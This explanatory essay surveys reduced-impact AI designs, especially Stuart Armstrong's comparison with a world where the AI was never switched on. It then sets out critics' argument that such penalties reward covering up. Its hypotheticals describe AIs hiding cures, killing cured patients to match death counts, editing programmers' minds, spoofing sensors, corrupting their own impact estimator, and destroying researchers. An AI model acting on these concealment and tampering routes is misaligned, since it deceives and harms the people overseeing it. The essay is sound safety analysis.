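# Never-activated counterfactuals and the incentive for an AI to erase its own traces

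## What it means to compare the world with one where the AI was never switched on

A reduced-impact, or low-impact, AI is a proposed system that pursues a task while keeping its other effects on the world small. AI safety researchers devised the idea for systems much more capable than people, whose plans nobody could check in detail. In the best-known designs, by Stuart Armstrong, then of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the AI predicts how the world will go now that it is running and how the world would have gone if it had never been switched on. The larger the gap between the two predictions, the larger the penalty to the AI's score. The dispute over these designs is about what a very capable AI would do to keep that gap small.

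### From forbidden harms to a penalty on change

Goals that sound harmless can be dangerous when a very powerful AI pursues them. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives three examples: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A system with modest abilities would pursue these as its owners intended, but a very powerful one has more options, and some of them score better. It can seize the Earth's resources to make paperclips and launch missions to other planets for more. It can end the spam by shutting down the internet, and end the cancer by killing the patient and destroying all her cells. These actions all serve the goals as stated, because a goal that mentions only paperclips, for example, gives no weight to anything that paperclip production destroys.

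Designers can add prohibitions, but there is no natural point at which the list is complete. John Danaher gives an example in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a Philosophical Disquisitions post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Because people come to harm all the time, a literal-minded superintelligence might put everyone into an artificial coma. A stricter definition of harm would rule out the comas but leave other loopholes. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Low impact*, an article on the website Arbital. He argues that a list of dangerous effects covers only the dangers people thought of when writing it, and that an AI that acquires new abilities can do damage the list doesn't cover.

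The alternative is to penalise an AI for changing the world, whether or not the change is bad. Yudkowsky hoped that "have fewer side effects" would have a simpler core than "avoid bad effects", because nobody would have to spell out what is bad. His test case, which *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats, is to get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and do nothing else. The penalty is meant to enforce the "do nothing else" part.

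Bostrom calls this family of approaches domesticity. Designers give the AI motives that confine it to acting on a small scale in a narrow setting, so they don't have to specify good behaviour for every situation. Danaher cautions that the AI's idea of a small effect would have to match ours. Victoria Krakovna, who has designed impact measures, went further on the podcast AXRP (2021), doubting that such a measure could be both useful and independent of human values. If she is right, penalising change reduces what designers must specify but does not eliminate it.

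Armstrong developed the idea publicly, largely on the discussion site LessWrong. He set out several candidate measures in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) and asked readers for mathematical help. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* followed in February 2013. In *Reduced impact AI* (November 2013), he required a future without evidence that the AI had ever run, apart from whatever passed through one exempt output channel. His paper with Benjamin Levinstein is dated 2015, a year after Bostrom's book, and appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2017.

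### The goal and its ceiling

These versions share a form. The AI maximises

u − μR

where u is the task goal, R is the penalty for changing the rest of the world, and μ is the weight that sets how much the penalty counts.

The task utility u has a ceiling, while the penalty μR can grow without limit. In Armstrong's 2012 post, for example, a paperclip maker's u grows with each clip up to a thousand and then stays flat. If that ceiling is set at 1, any plan with μR above 1 scores below 0 however well it does at the task, while doing nothing scores about 0, provided that it carries no penalty. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, argued in the comments under the post that a bounded AI would avoid drastic measures if designers could find a penalty that was reliably at least 1 for such measures but still let some useful action score better than doing nothing. Without the ceiling the argument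 fails, because an AI that turned the planet into paperclips could gain enough u to outweigh any fixed penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a value of u close to the ceiling should be fairly easy to reach.

Capping the AI's goal is not enough. A participant in the reading group behind *Superintelligence 14* (2014) recalled Bostrom's warning that an AI with the goal of making exactly ten paperclips might still fill the universe with computers. It can always look for better ways to count its clips, so the penalty has to outweigh what the AI would gain from the extra counting.

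The weight μ is hard to choose. The AI does nothing if μ is very large, and behaves as though there were no penalty if it is very small. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a high μ and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They judge this unsafe because designers might take a million steps with no result and then, on the next one, skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one.

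### Making "never switched on" a physical event

R must measure change from some reference point, called a baseline. If the baseline were the state of the world at the moment of activation, R would also count changes caused by other people and the weather. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI that measured itself this way would have reason to force everything back to where it started. Comparing the world with how it would have gone without the AI avoids this incentive, because ordinary change happens on both sides of the comparison.

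Armstrong also gave a more specific argument for that standard. If an unrestrained superintelligence is at large, its goal is the most important thing to know about the future. For example, who wins the next American presidential election hardly matters if an AI is about to cover the world with smiley faces. Conversely, a reduced-impact AI is one whose existence makes little difference to predictions about the future.

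Naiff and Goel group the world where the AI was never switched on with one where it runs but takes the null action, the option that counts as doing nothing, such as printing an empty string. The two standards can give different results, because an idle machine still draws current and people may know that it is there.

"If the AI had never been switched on" is vague. The AI might have stayed off because its makers went bankrupt or because a war broke out, and those would be very different worlds. Armstrong therefore ties the difference to one small physical event. The signal that switches the AI on travels down a wire and crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The activation event X is the signal getting through. If the gas blocks the signal (not-X), the AI stays off. The never-activated world is the world the AI expects given not-X. In the slightly more elaborate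 2012 version, a "master" AI writes the program for a "disciple" AI and sends it down the wire, and a failure erases the program on the way.

Armstrong (2010) had earlier used a random event for a different purpose in *Utility indifference*, to make an AI indifferent to whether explosives beside it went off. He adjusted the AI's goal so that it valued both outcomes of a random event X equally. He recommended using a quantum measurement for X, or failing that a coin toss in a chaotic environment, so that the probability would stay fixed and the AI could not discover in advance that one outcome was impossible.

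The chance of failure can be very small, which suits designers who have built an AI in order to use it. For any feature A of the future,

P(A | not-X) = P(A and not-X) / P(not-X).

Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, and the Shanghai stock exchange closes higher a year later in half of those cases. The probability of a higher close, given a blocked signal, is half a millionth divided by one millionth, which is one half. If the failure were a thousand times rarer, both numbers would shrink a thousandfold and the answer would still be one half. The calculation fails only if the probability of a blocked signal is exactly zero, because zero divided by zero is undefined. Armstrong warned about this division by zero in 2010.

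Once the AI is running, it knows that X happened, and given that knowledge, not-X is impossible. In Armstrong's November 2013 post, the AI therefore starts from background information from before the signal and treats its own absence as an ordinary physical possibility. The AI must also identify the right event in its model of the world. Armstrong acknowledged this problem in 2012 but thought it much simpler than the problems facing other ways of defining a counterfactual.

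### What not-X brings with it

Conditioning on not-X means asking what the AI should expect on learning that the signal failed. The answer can differ from what would have happened if someone had stopped the signal, because the failure may have a cause that also affects other things. Suppose the gas blocks the signal mostly during drops in the mains voltage. Not-X would then be evidence of a power cut, so the city would be dark in the never-activated world, and a running AI could lower its penalty by putting out the lights. A causal comparison avoids this because it changes the signal but not the power supply.

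Armstrong and Levinstein mention the causal version in a footnote but use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. The choice makes little difference if engineers can isolate the event X, because both versions give the same answer when X has no link to anything earlier. A good quantum measurement roughly meets this condition.

Another difficulty is that people go on acting in the never-activated world. Engineers who see a failure that should almost never occur may decide that all their models are wrong and behave wildly, or they may feel embarrassed and press the switch again. The retry damages the comparison more, because if it produces the same AI, the "never-activated" world contains that AI too, and the AI could change a great deal without departing from the standard.

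*Humans get different counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) proposes a fix in which the signal first passes through a gate, Y, that blocks it one time in a hundred, and then through X, which blocks it with a tiny probability ε. The AI still uses not-X as its baseline. If the AI doesn't turn on, people outside cannot tell which stage blocked the signal. They will assume it was Y, and they will be right with probability of about 1 − 100ε, or 99.99% if ε is one in a million. A one-in-a-hundred failure won't make them doubt their understanding of physics. It is also common enough to plan for, so the designers can commit beforehand not to try again immediately. The fix depends on their keeping that commitment.

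### Why the AI sits in a closed room

This preparation does not work if a crowd watches the AI being switched on. If the press films the activation and onlookers post about it, the world where the AI was switched on differs from the world where it was not from the first minute. The AI did not choose that difference, but it would be penalized for it even if it did nothing. In 2012 Armstrong let the disciple AI move around an open factory and set aside the long-term social effects of its success by assumption, though he admitted that it was not clear how to justify this. By November 2013 he had put the AI in a room.

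Safety researchers often propose to "box" an AI, meaning to confine it so that it cannot act on the outside world. Armstrong's room looks like such a box, but he wrote that it was there to give the AI "some privacy", and he assumed that the AI was mobile and had enough tools to do whatever it wanted. After an hour, the designers overwrite the AI's mind and shake the room vigorously. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise explain that the walls keep people from seeing whether the AI is active, so that any visible effect comes from its decisions rather than its mere existence.

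Even then the two worlds cannot match exactly. Armstrong pointed out in 2012 that if a plant in his back garden had been a different species, it would have interacted differently with the particles around it, and within eight minutes the atoms in the sun would have been in different positions. Yudkowsky's article gives the example of a thumb twitch, whose gravitational effects eventually reach atoms on the far side of the galaxy. Even an AI that only sits in its room and thinks moves electrons. If R simply counted the things affected, every action would carry the same maximal penalty, and the penalty would no longer influence which action the AI chose.

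Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge. R has to isolate the differences that matter. It can do this by coarse-graining, which treats worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of features, or by measuring how much evidence of the AI a later observer could find.

On either approach, R depends only on how the world turns out, not on how the AI brought that about. An AI can keep R small by leaving the world alone, but it might also do a great deal and then reverse or disguise it until what remains resembles the world that not-X would have produced. Armstrong himself described the closed room as giving the AI "the option of pretending it never existed", and that option is as useful to an AI with something to hide as to one that has done nothing. This leaves open whether a very capable AI would match the never-activated world by refraining from action or by covering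 up what it had done.

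## The case for demanding that the AI leave no detectable trace

A very capable AI might be able to hide its effects from any human inspector, so Armstrong imagined an inspector that it could not expect to fool. In *Reduced impact AI*, someone returns after fifty years to look for evidence that a certain Mr Y ever existed. Mr Y had a reduced impact if a thorough analysis of the Earth and the surrounding solar system, using the most sophisticated computers, finds no evidence for or against his existence. An AI that passed this test would have changed very little, whatever its goal was.

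Armstrong and Levinstein use the example of an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London of whom no record remains, but they caution that the missing person must be described carefully. Nobody can tell today whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper with exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888. Only the hair count makes this uncertain, since the killer certainly left traces. For an AI, the activation event X removes this difficulty, because the inspector only has to decide whether the signal got through.

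Armstrong offers undetectability as a sufficient condition for low impact but doesn't claim that it is necessary. Many people have little effect on the world yet leave a detectable trace, such as a birth certificate. A test this strict will reject some harmless AIs, so designers will lose some usefulness but no safety.

The condition is attractive because the AI never has to judge whether a changed world is better or worse. A commenter asked why it should be any easier to build than coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's scheme needs ways to extract people's preferences, combine them, extrapolate them and catch mistakes, and that nobody has any of these even in principle. By contrast, he wrote, "reduced impact requires that we solve physics and position".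 The AI must predict how matter behaves and locate itself and X in its model of the world.

Krakovna's doubt about value-free measures, which she credited on AXRP to the researcher Rohin Shah, still applies. She cited Armstrong's own example of a bucket of water, in which judging the impact requires some knowledge of human preferences. The undetectability test stays value-free by counting every detectable difference against the AI, so it also forbids most of the changes people would want.

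The condition also misses things that matter to people but leave no mark by year fifty, the only time the inspector sees the world. Armstrong mentions a benign case, an AI that makes people's deaths more pleasant in ways nobody could later detect. An AI that made deaths more painful would also pass if the pain left no record. The test therefore protects the future from year fifty onwards much better than it protects the people who live before then.

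### The bomb and the cloud

*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (February 2013), Armstrong's first full design along these lines, used the master and disciple AIs from his 2012 post, with X = 1 if the disciple's code is copied across and X = 0 if the copying fails. An antimatter bomb destroys the site afterwards, and a chaotic cloud scrambles whatever the blast throws out. The bomb would also destroy any paperclips, so the set-up could test the penalty but not do useful work.

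Splitting the job between two AIs makes the comparison cleaner. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the master's only action is to produce the code, so the random event can cancel everything the master does. The master exists whether X is 1 or 0, so its presence doesn't count as impact, and the penalty covers only the disciple.

The penalty is

|P(future | X = 1) − P(future | X = 0)|,

the gap between the probability of a given future with the disciple and the probability of the same future without it. Suppose the master is choosing between two programs. With the first, the disciple bends wire until the bomb goes off, and the Moon is 99.9% likely to be intact in ten years, just as it would be with no disciple. With the second, the disciple escapes and mines the Moon for metal, and the probability falls to 1%. On this one feature the gap is 0 for the first program and 0.989 for the second.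 If u can't exceed 1 and μ is 10, the second program scores at best 1 − 9.89 = −8.89, so the master writes the first.

The master has to estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract. Armstrong warned in 2012 against estimating the difference between the two worlds directly. An AI can be sure that two worlds will differ somewhere without knowing where, so a direct estimate would make every program look equally disruptive.

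By November 2013 Armstrong had dropped the antimatter from his proposal. Instead, the closed room, the shaking and fifty years of ordinary decay would remove the traces of a quiet AI. He told a commenter that a more destructive ending would allow an earlier inspection, but that he had wanted to move away from using a bomb.

### A slice of the future and two estimators

The November design specifies what the inspector can see. Armstrong defines a slice of the future, s, as every point fifty years ahead along any path a physical object could follow, thickened to about a metre. Nothing can get from the present to a date sixty years ahead without crossing this slice. A probe that the AI sends to another star would cross it too.

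S is the position and velocity of every particle in the slice, with some noise added. The post assumes classical physics, so without the noise a perfect reasoner could run events backwards and see whether the signal had got through. Every AI would then be detectable, however little it did.

A commenter objected that the noise would have to be set exactly right. Too much would let the AI take over the world undetected, while too little would leave overwhelming evidence of the AI whatever it did, and there would be no reason to expect that minimising this evidence would keep its impact low. Armstrong thought the level didn't need to be so exact. An hour's activity in a closed room is very hard to detect fifty years later even with minimal noise, while an AI spreading across the universe would be detectable despite a lot of noise, if only because people would have recorded it and broadcast messages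 about it. This is plausible for those two extremes, but Armstrong gives no calculation for anything in between.

A commenter worried that an AI might leave the slice looking ordinary while biasing what came afterwards, for example by changing the chances of future AI development. The commenter proposed a second slice at sixty years, since a bias too subtle to see in year fifty would probably have become visible or died out by then. Armstrong liked the idea and suggested making s the whole interval between the two dates.

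Armstrong has the AI imagine the inspection, because it might fool any human inspector and there might be no humans left. He distinguishes an ideal version of the AI's ability to estimate probabilities, P, which has almost unlimited memory and time, from the bounded version that actually runs, P'. P' can't calculate everything that P would, but it can make sensible estimates of P's results. In the same way, someone who can't factor a very long number can still be confident that a big enough computer could.

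Armstrong's strongest argument against the charge that his AI would hide what it did is that P can think of anything P' can. If the AI thinks of a clever place to hide a factory, it has to expect that P would look there.

The penalty is the likelihood ratio that the AI expects P to find:

R = E'[ P(S | X, B) / P(S | not-X, B) ].

B is the background knowledge from before activation, and E' is the average as P' estimates it. A ratio near 1 means that the slice holds little evidence that the AI was on. The AI takes the action that makes R smallest.

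Armstrong titled this section of the post "A very complicated way of doing nothing". The formula has no task goal at this point, so the AI only tries to make the world look as it would if the signal had failed, and the obvious way to do that is to do nothing. Armstrong then adds a task goal u, which brings back the difficulty of choosing μ.

He does give one case where undetectable work seems possible. If a stream of paperclips pours into and out of the room, and nobody has kept careful count, the AI can add a few and nobody would find the difference in fifty years. But this allows only a tiny amount of useful work, and for anything larger he turns to the exempt output channel.

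One commenter asked what the reduced-impact design added to an ordinary box. Armstrong conceded that, for the moment, a reduced-impact AI differed little from a really well boxed one. Other commenters made a better case for the design than he did. A physical box can leak through sound, electromagnetic waves, guards whom the AI can bribe, and perhaps undiscovered physics, and a more capable AI will find more of these leaks. A reduced-impact AI has no incentive to use them, and it gets better at predicting what traces it would leave as it grows more capable.

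### What the likelihood ratio penalises

A small calculation shows how this penalty behaves. Let p be the probability of some outcome in the slice if the AI is on, and q its probability if the AI is off. The AI knows that it is on, so it averages the ratio p/q using the probabilities p:

R = Σ p × (p/q) = Σ p²/q,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Because the p's add up to 1 and so do the q's,

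R − 1 = Σ (p − q)²/q.

A square is never negative, so R is at least 1. It equals 1 only if p and q agree for every outcome. To reach the minimum, the AI must make every possible future exactly as likely as it would have been without the AI.

Suppose the inspector can check only whether the room's floor has a scratch. If a scratch has probability 0.6 with the AI on and 0.5 with it off, R is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5, or 1.04. If those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, R is about 98.

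| Chance of the trace if the AI is on | Chance of the trace if the AI is off | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | about 98 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | about 101 |

An AI that makes a scratch less likely than it would have been receives the same penalty as one that makes it more likely by the same amount. Polishing the floor therefore doesn't help, because an unusually clean floor is also evidence. The last row of the table describes a trace that the AI will probably not leave, such as a readable fragment of its own log. The AI has only a 1% chance of leaving the fragment, but the chance of it turning up would have been one in a million if the AI had stayed off. The AI is penalized slightly more for that small risk than for the near-certain scratch in the row above. The penalty is therefore severe for an AI that gambles on nobody finding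 distinctive evidence.

Faint traces also accumulate. If traces are independent, their ratios multiply, so a hundred traces of the 0.6-against-0.5 kind give 1.04^100, or about 50. An AI would therefore gain little by spreading its effects thinly over a large enough number of places.

The result depends on averaging over what happens when the AI is on. If designers averaged over worlds where it is off, they would get Σ q × (p/q) = Σ p. This sum is 1 for every action (so long as no outcome is possible only with the AI on), so the penalty would not constrain the AI at all. Even an AI that behaves perfectly and leaves no trace has an R of 1, so it receives a penalty of μ. Subtracting 1 from R removes this penalty without changing which action is best.

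### How much of the future the inspector has to see

An ideal inspector with the whole slice might detect any AI, even one that does very little. If so, R would be large for every action. Armstrong and Yudkowsky worked on this problem when Yudkowsky visited the Future of Humanity Institute in November 2013. They proposed measuring how much data the inspector needs to notice the AI.

*Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) describes two computers in similarly shielded rooms. One runs "clippy", an AI designed to maximise paperclips, and the other runs "run-e", a simple program that works through the digits of the number e until someone deletes it. A random event like X decides whether each of them starts. Fifty years later, a hypothetical superintelligence samples data at random from the universe. If clippy has operated unchecked, the superintelligence will soon find paperclips, planetary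 crusts stripped of iron or light from distant factories. Clippy counts as having reduced impact if the superintelligence needs as much data to reach a likelihood ratio of 90 to 1 on whether clippy was on as it does for run-e.

The comparison with run-e gives designers a standard they can understand. Clippy may leave as much evidence as a harmless machine does. Demanding no evidence at all would be asking too much, because even a computer that only calculates digits emits some radiation.

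Armstrong himself pointed out the "obvious failure mode". Clippy could expand across the universe, find out whether run-e had been on, and spread that information everywhere along with its paperclips. Evidence about run-e would then be as plentiful as evidence about clippy, and clippy would pass. He suggested counting only evidence about run-e that isn't also evidence about clippy, and wrote that the point needed more thought.

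Armstrong and Levinstein dropped run-e and used a fixed threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary. They draw a random share ρ of the data in the slice and define

R = the smallest ρ at which the expected likelihood ratio, or its inverse, is greater than 10.

The inverse ratio, q/p, is meant to detect evidence that the AI was off. It does nothing when averaged over worlds where the AI is on, because Σ p × (q/p) can never exceed 1.

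Suppose the slice holds a million items of data, and a cautious AI has left a hundred independent traces of the 0.6-against-0.5 kind. The inspector needs about 59 of them, since 1.04 to the power of 59 is just over 10. Collecting that many by random sampling takes nearly 60% of the data, so R is nearly 0.6. If the AI has instead turned the planets into paperclips, almost any single item is enough evidence, so R is about one in a million.

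R works backwards as a penalty because it rises as the AI gets harder to detect. An AI maximising u − μR would be penalised more for being discreet than for taking over the solar system. Designers could fix this by inverting the measure. With 1/ρ, the penalty is about 1.7 for the cautious AI and a million for the paperclip world. They could also use 1 − ρ, but that never exceeds 1, so a big enough impact would no longer outweigh every possible gain in u.

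The share of the data that P needs to detect an AI is a better measure than the full-data ratio in one important way, because it distinguishes AIs that leave faint traces from those that leave obvious ones even when P would eventually detect both. But it gives up the original guarantee that low impact follows from undetectability. An AI that P can detect with 60% of the data has left a trace, so whether its impact is low depends on how the designers set the threshold.

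### Whether anyone would need to know

Armstrong had a related idea in 2012. Besides looking for physical evidence of the AI, one can ask how useful it would be to know that the AI was on. In an ordinary year, the name of the next American president matters more than the existence of some intricate combination of lights and sounds that can hack a human mind, if one exists. If a superintelligence is trying to take over, the weakness in human minds matters more, because the AI can exploit it. A low-impact AI should not change the relative importance of such facts. To take over the world within this limit, the AI could use only facts that were going to be important anyway, and would have to use them in the right proportions.

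He had no clear way to measure importance in 2012. Armstrong and Levinstein later proposed one based on utility functions, which are rules that assign a score to each possible world. They take a large set of utility functions, 𝒰, and a large set of facts that could be true whether or not the AI is on. R is then the largest value of

|E(u' | facts, X) − E(u' | facts, not-X)|

over every u' in 𝒰 and every selection of the facts. If u' counts the trees in the Amazon, for instance, then R is large when learning that the AI was on changes the number of trees one should expect.

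The selection of facts prevents a simple evasion. An AI could plant forests if next summer is wet and fell them if it is dry, in amounts that leave the average number of trees unchanged. Someone who knew only that the AI was on would expect the same number of trees as before, but someone who also knew whether the summer was wet or dry would expect a different number.

This version brings human values back in. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, should choose 𝒰 so that it probably contains people's actual or potential utility functions. Designers should then add others to cover dangers nobody has thought of, and leave out any function that cares directly about whether X happened. This is easier than writing down human values, because nobody has to say which utility function is correct. But someone has to make sure 𝒰 includes what people care about, so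 designers need more than physics here, unlike with the slice.

### What the case assumes

All these measures require the AI to treat its own absence as possible. Armstrong ensures that it does by banning what he calls anthropic reasoning. Even with the ban, the AI can reason badly if not-X is very improbable. In a comment under *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015), Christiano warned that assuming extremely unlikely events can produce strange beliefs, including sceptical hypotheses about the world.

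Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a trillion, and the AI assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to being in a simulation whose operators block half of all signals. When it assumes that the signal failed, the simulation becomes about 500 times as likely as an ordinary failure. The AI would then try to match whatever it thinks happens in the simulation. Designers who want to use their AI should therefore make failure rare, but not so rare that a simulation becomes the more likely explanation for a blocked signal.

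The AI's symbols must also refer to the right things. When a commenter pointed out that the AI might misidentify itself or X, Armstrong agreed that the method fails if it does. A mistake about X could do as much harm as a mistake about human welfare. If the AI took X to be the current in the wire to the room's lamp, for example, it would conceal whether the lamp had been on, and nothing in R would discourage it from mining the Moon.

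Another assumption is that judging each AI separately is enough. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact even if no single one does. They propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they describe this as a patch, not a proof that nothing else can go wrong.

They seem least sure of the assumption that the penalty will survive when the AI modifies itself. The AI calculates the penalty, R, with its own estimator, P', so it can lower R either by changing the world less or by changing the calculation. If it replaced P' with a cruder program that found no difference between any two futures, it would incur no further penalty.

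Arguably, the AI wouldn't make this replacement, because it would use its present P' to decide and would foresee that its blinded successor would leave traces everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein write that this argument "does not feel fully reassuring", because careless programming could defeat it. If the code defines P' as whatever comes out of a certain box, the AI can open the box and alter it. The same could happen if R depended on how the AI processed its data before passing it to P' and the designers had not protected that step.

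A commenter on the November 2013 post proposed attacking the ideal inspector, P, instead, by planting something in the slice that would corrupt P when it read the data. Armstrong replied that no physical attack can reach P because it is a theoretical construction, but he thought the possibility of hacking P' was worth considering.

Armstrong and Levinstein also accept AI researcher Steve Omohundro's more general argument that an agent whose goal is not a utility function will try to change that goal if it can. They say that R is not a utility function. Armstrong planned to work out in later papers what such goals become under self-modification, and hoped to find a utility function that expressed low impact directly.

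## The case that such a demand rewards covering up

An AI that disturbs the world and then puts it back gets the same penalty as one that never disturbed it, and critics of reduced impact base their case on this. One commenter under *The mathematics of reduced impact* described the AI's aim as "a minimisation of net influence", which allows any further influence that "reduces the difference that previous influence caused".

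The near-certain scratch on the floor gave an R of about 98. If the AI then fills and sands the floor until a visible scratch is no more likely than it would have been without the AI, R falls to 1. In this case the incentive is welcome, since most people want a machine to clean up after itself. But the formula contains only probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Saving a patient who would have died of cancer also raises R, and the AI gains by undoing that change too.

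Armstrong saw part of this problem in 2012. He didn't want an AI to seize the world with nanotechnology and rearrange it afterwards to lower its penalty, so in the comments he proposed penalising the largest deviation at any moment. A scratch that lasted an hour would then incur a penalty of 98 whatever the AI did later. This removes the reward for late repairs, but an AI still gains by keeping a difference from ever appearing, for example by hiding a cure from the first minute. It also removes a good incentive, because an AI that has already incurred a penalty of 98 gets no extra penalty for further differences up to that size.

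Another commenter thought that the penalty was being applied at the wrong level if a large deliberate impact could avoid it by cancelling a large accidental one, and suggested applying it to each of the AI's subgoals. Someone replied by asking how to compute a subgoal's impact in a way that would change anything. The proposal has no formula for that, and the commenter who made it admitted that it requires an AI whose subgoals stay well defined while it modifies itself.

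### A penalty as a reason to seek power

Yudkowsky raised the best-known objection in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He predicted that the AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the knock-on effects of its own existence and force the world close to the path it would have taken without the AI. Giving some features of the world more weight than others would not help. He wrote that a huge penalty over the state of the world was "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power".

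His objection is that the ceiling meant to make the design safe limits u but not μR. Suppose that every course open to the AI carries a penalty of 50 unless it intervenes further. The task is worth at most 1 point and cancelling differences is worth up to 50, so the AI would mostly work to minimise the penalty rather than make paperclips. Because R covers the whole world, the AI can lower it further by controlling more of the world, however modest its task.

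The AI can also put its effort into very unlikely events. *Low impact* recalls an impact penalty that someone wrote on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. An AI with this penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. Armstrong's likelihood ratio has the same form, since each outcome contributes p²/q. If a trace had one chance in 10¹⁵ of appearing without the AI (q), and the AI has one chance in a million of leaving it (p), that outcome alone adds 1,000 to R. With μ at 1, ensuring the trace never appears is worth a thousand times as much as the task.

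Yudkowsky's article uses the term stasis incentives for the pressure to hold the world to a fixed course. It measures impact from the null action, not from the failure of the activation signal, but the pressure is similar because the AI is again trying to match a course of events that it did not choose. Asked to cure cancer with minimal impact, the AI might spread across the galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state. Asked to paint all cars pink, it might use nanomachines that also quietly build a weather-control system. The system would not undo the disturbance that the paint job had already caused, but it would stop the AI's later actions from disturbing the weather again. (The quarrel over sneezes and hurricanes in the 2012 comments was about whether such chaotic effects would count in the first place.)

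### How an AI could close the gap

The most direct way to cover up an effect is to add an opposite one. *Low impact* describes an AI that cures cancer, but whose model of the world includes the number of people who die each year, so it acts to hold that number steady. If cancer would have killed ten million people in some year, the AI causes ten million other deaths to restore the total. More detailed inspection doesn't make this safer. If the inspector can also check who died, the AI does best to kill the cured patients themselves at about the time cancer would have killed them, since the task goal u still counts them as cured.

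Many effects spread because people learn about something and act on it. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had done anything, and that this might affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole future development of AI. A commenter wrote in 2012 that an advanced AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips may realise that its existence will change the universe, mostly because people will learn about AI from it.

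So the easiest way to lower R will often be to influence what people know, see or do. An AI that has cured some patients could keep the cure secret, so that no hospital changes its plans and nobody comes looking for the AI. In Yudkowsky's article, the AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken the null action. The pink-car AI might obscure people's vision so that they can't see the new colour. A weaker version of an AI could behave well in every test because it couldn't yet edit brains.

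If designers use coarse-graining, measuring an AI's impact through broad quantities such as GDP, the AI can tamper with the instruments. Armstrong accepted in *The mathematics of reduced impact* that a disciple AI might in theory take over the cosmos while making little difference to GDP. He thought it more plausible that the AI would leave the GDP measurements it received unchanged. A commenter made a similar argument about another of his examples, the amount of iron in the atmosphere, pointing out that a program can track the iron only through a sensor's output and that the AI can subvert the sensor.

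Suppose a sensor counts the paperclips that leave a factory, and its reading is one of the chosen features. Disabling the sensor would keep the extra clip out of the count, but a dead sensor is also a difference, and Armstrong wanted a deviation in one feature to count as heavily as a deviation in all of them. His example was a guard who reports that no camera has seen an intruder, but that camera 5 is broken for some reason. The AI therefore does better to keep the sensor running and make it show the reading it would have given if the AI had never been activated.

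The proposal in the 2015 paper has the same vulnerability. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest defining the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as the output along a specific wire, so an AI that controls the wire controls that feature. They grant in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take over the world and set every feature as it liked, and they rely on the measure to catch the AI before it gets that far. Tampering with instruments would not fool the ideal inspector, P, which examines the particles themselves. The AI would have to destroy the physical evidence, which is much harder.

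An AI can also leave a replacement for itself. Armstrong wrote in *Reduced impact AI* that his AI would minimise its impact "by perfectly mimicking non-existence". A quiet AI does this by sitting still. An AI that has left the room could try to do it by leaving a replica of a machine that the activation signal never reached. If the designers have arranged for a chatbot to send a message if the signal fails, the AI has a reason to write exactly as the chatbot would.

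The remaining method makes the never-activated world match the real one. According to *Low impact*, Armstrong was the first to notice that two AIs with the same task can each count as having almost no impact. If either one does nothing, the other does all the work, so each AI's own contribution hardly matters, although together they change a great deal. An AI could build such a backup itself. If its later tasks are measured against the null action, this helps, because the backup is by then part of the world. The never-activated world, however, contains no such backup. Armstrong's standard is instead vulnerable to a retry after a failed signal. Suppose that if the first AI's activation signal failed, engineers would switch on a second AI three months later, and that both AIs reason alike. Each can set a destructive device to go off four months after the first signal was due. The device then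 goes off whether or not that signal gets through, so the two worlds match and the penalty stays at its minimum.

### The halting question

Wedrifid, a LessWrong commenter, made this case with an example in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. The example concerns an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which also has the goal of changing the world as little as possible. Researchers ask it whether a certain Turing machine halts. A Turing machine is an idealised computer program, and it halts if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. The oracle may answer with one word, yes or no.

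The oracle works out that the machine does halt. The machine is designed so that showing this amounts to proving a theorem. (For example, a program that searches for a number with some property and stops when it finds one will halt only if such a number exists.) The researchers have not realised that this proof is the missing step towards a new understanding of a detail of applied physics, which would lead to a new technology for producing energy. From what it knows of human psychology and economics, the oracle predicts that the technology would push history towards one of three diverging outcomes, each a large change.

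The oracle considers refusing to answer, but judges that a refusal would probably be worse than a "yes" because it would show the researchers how significant the answer is. It still has to minimise how much it changes, and Wedrifid ends its train of thought with "BOOM!" Wedrifid doesn't say what blows up, but presumably the oracle stops the technology by destroying the researchers or their work.

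To see why such a demand would reward covering up, suppose a correct answer is worth 1, μ is 1, and R is 0 when the two worlds match.

| Option | u | μR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" and do nothing else | 1 | 40 | −39 |
| Refuse to answer | 0 | 45 | −45 |
| Answer "yes" and stop the technology | 1 | 5 | −4 |

The explosion costs something too, but the peaceful options cost more.

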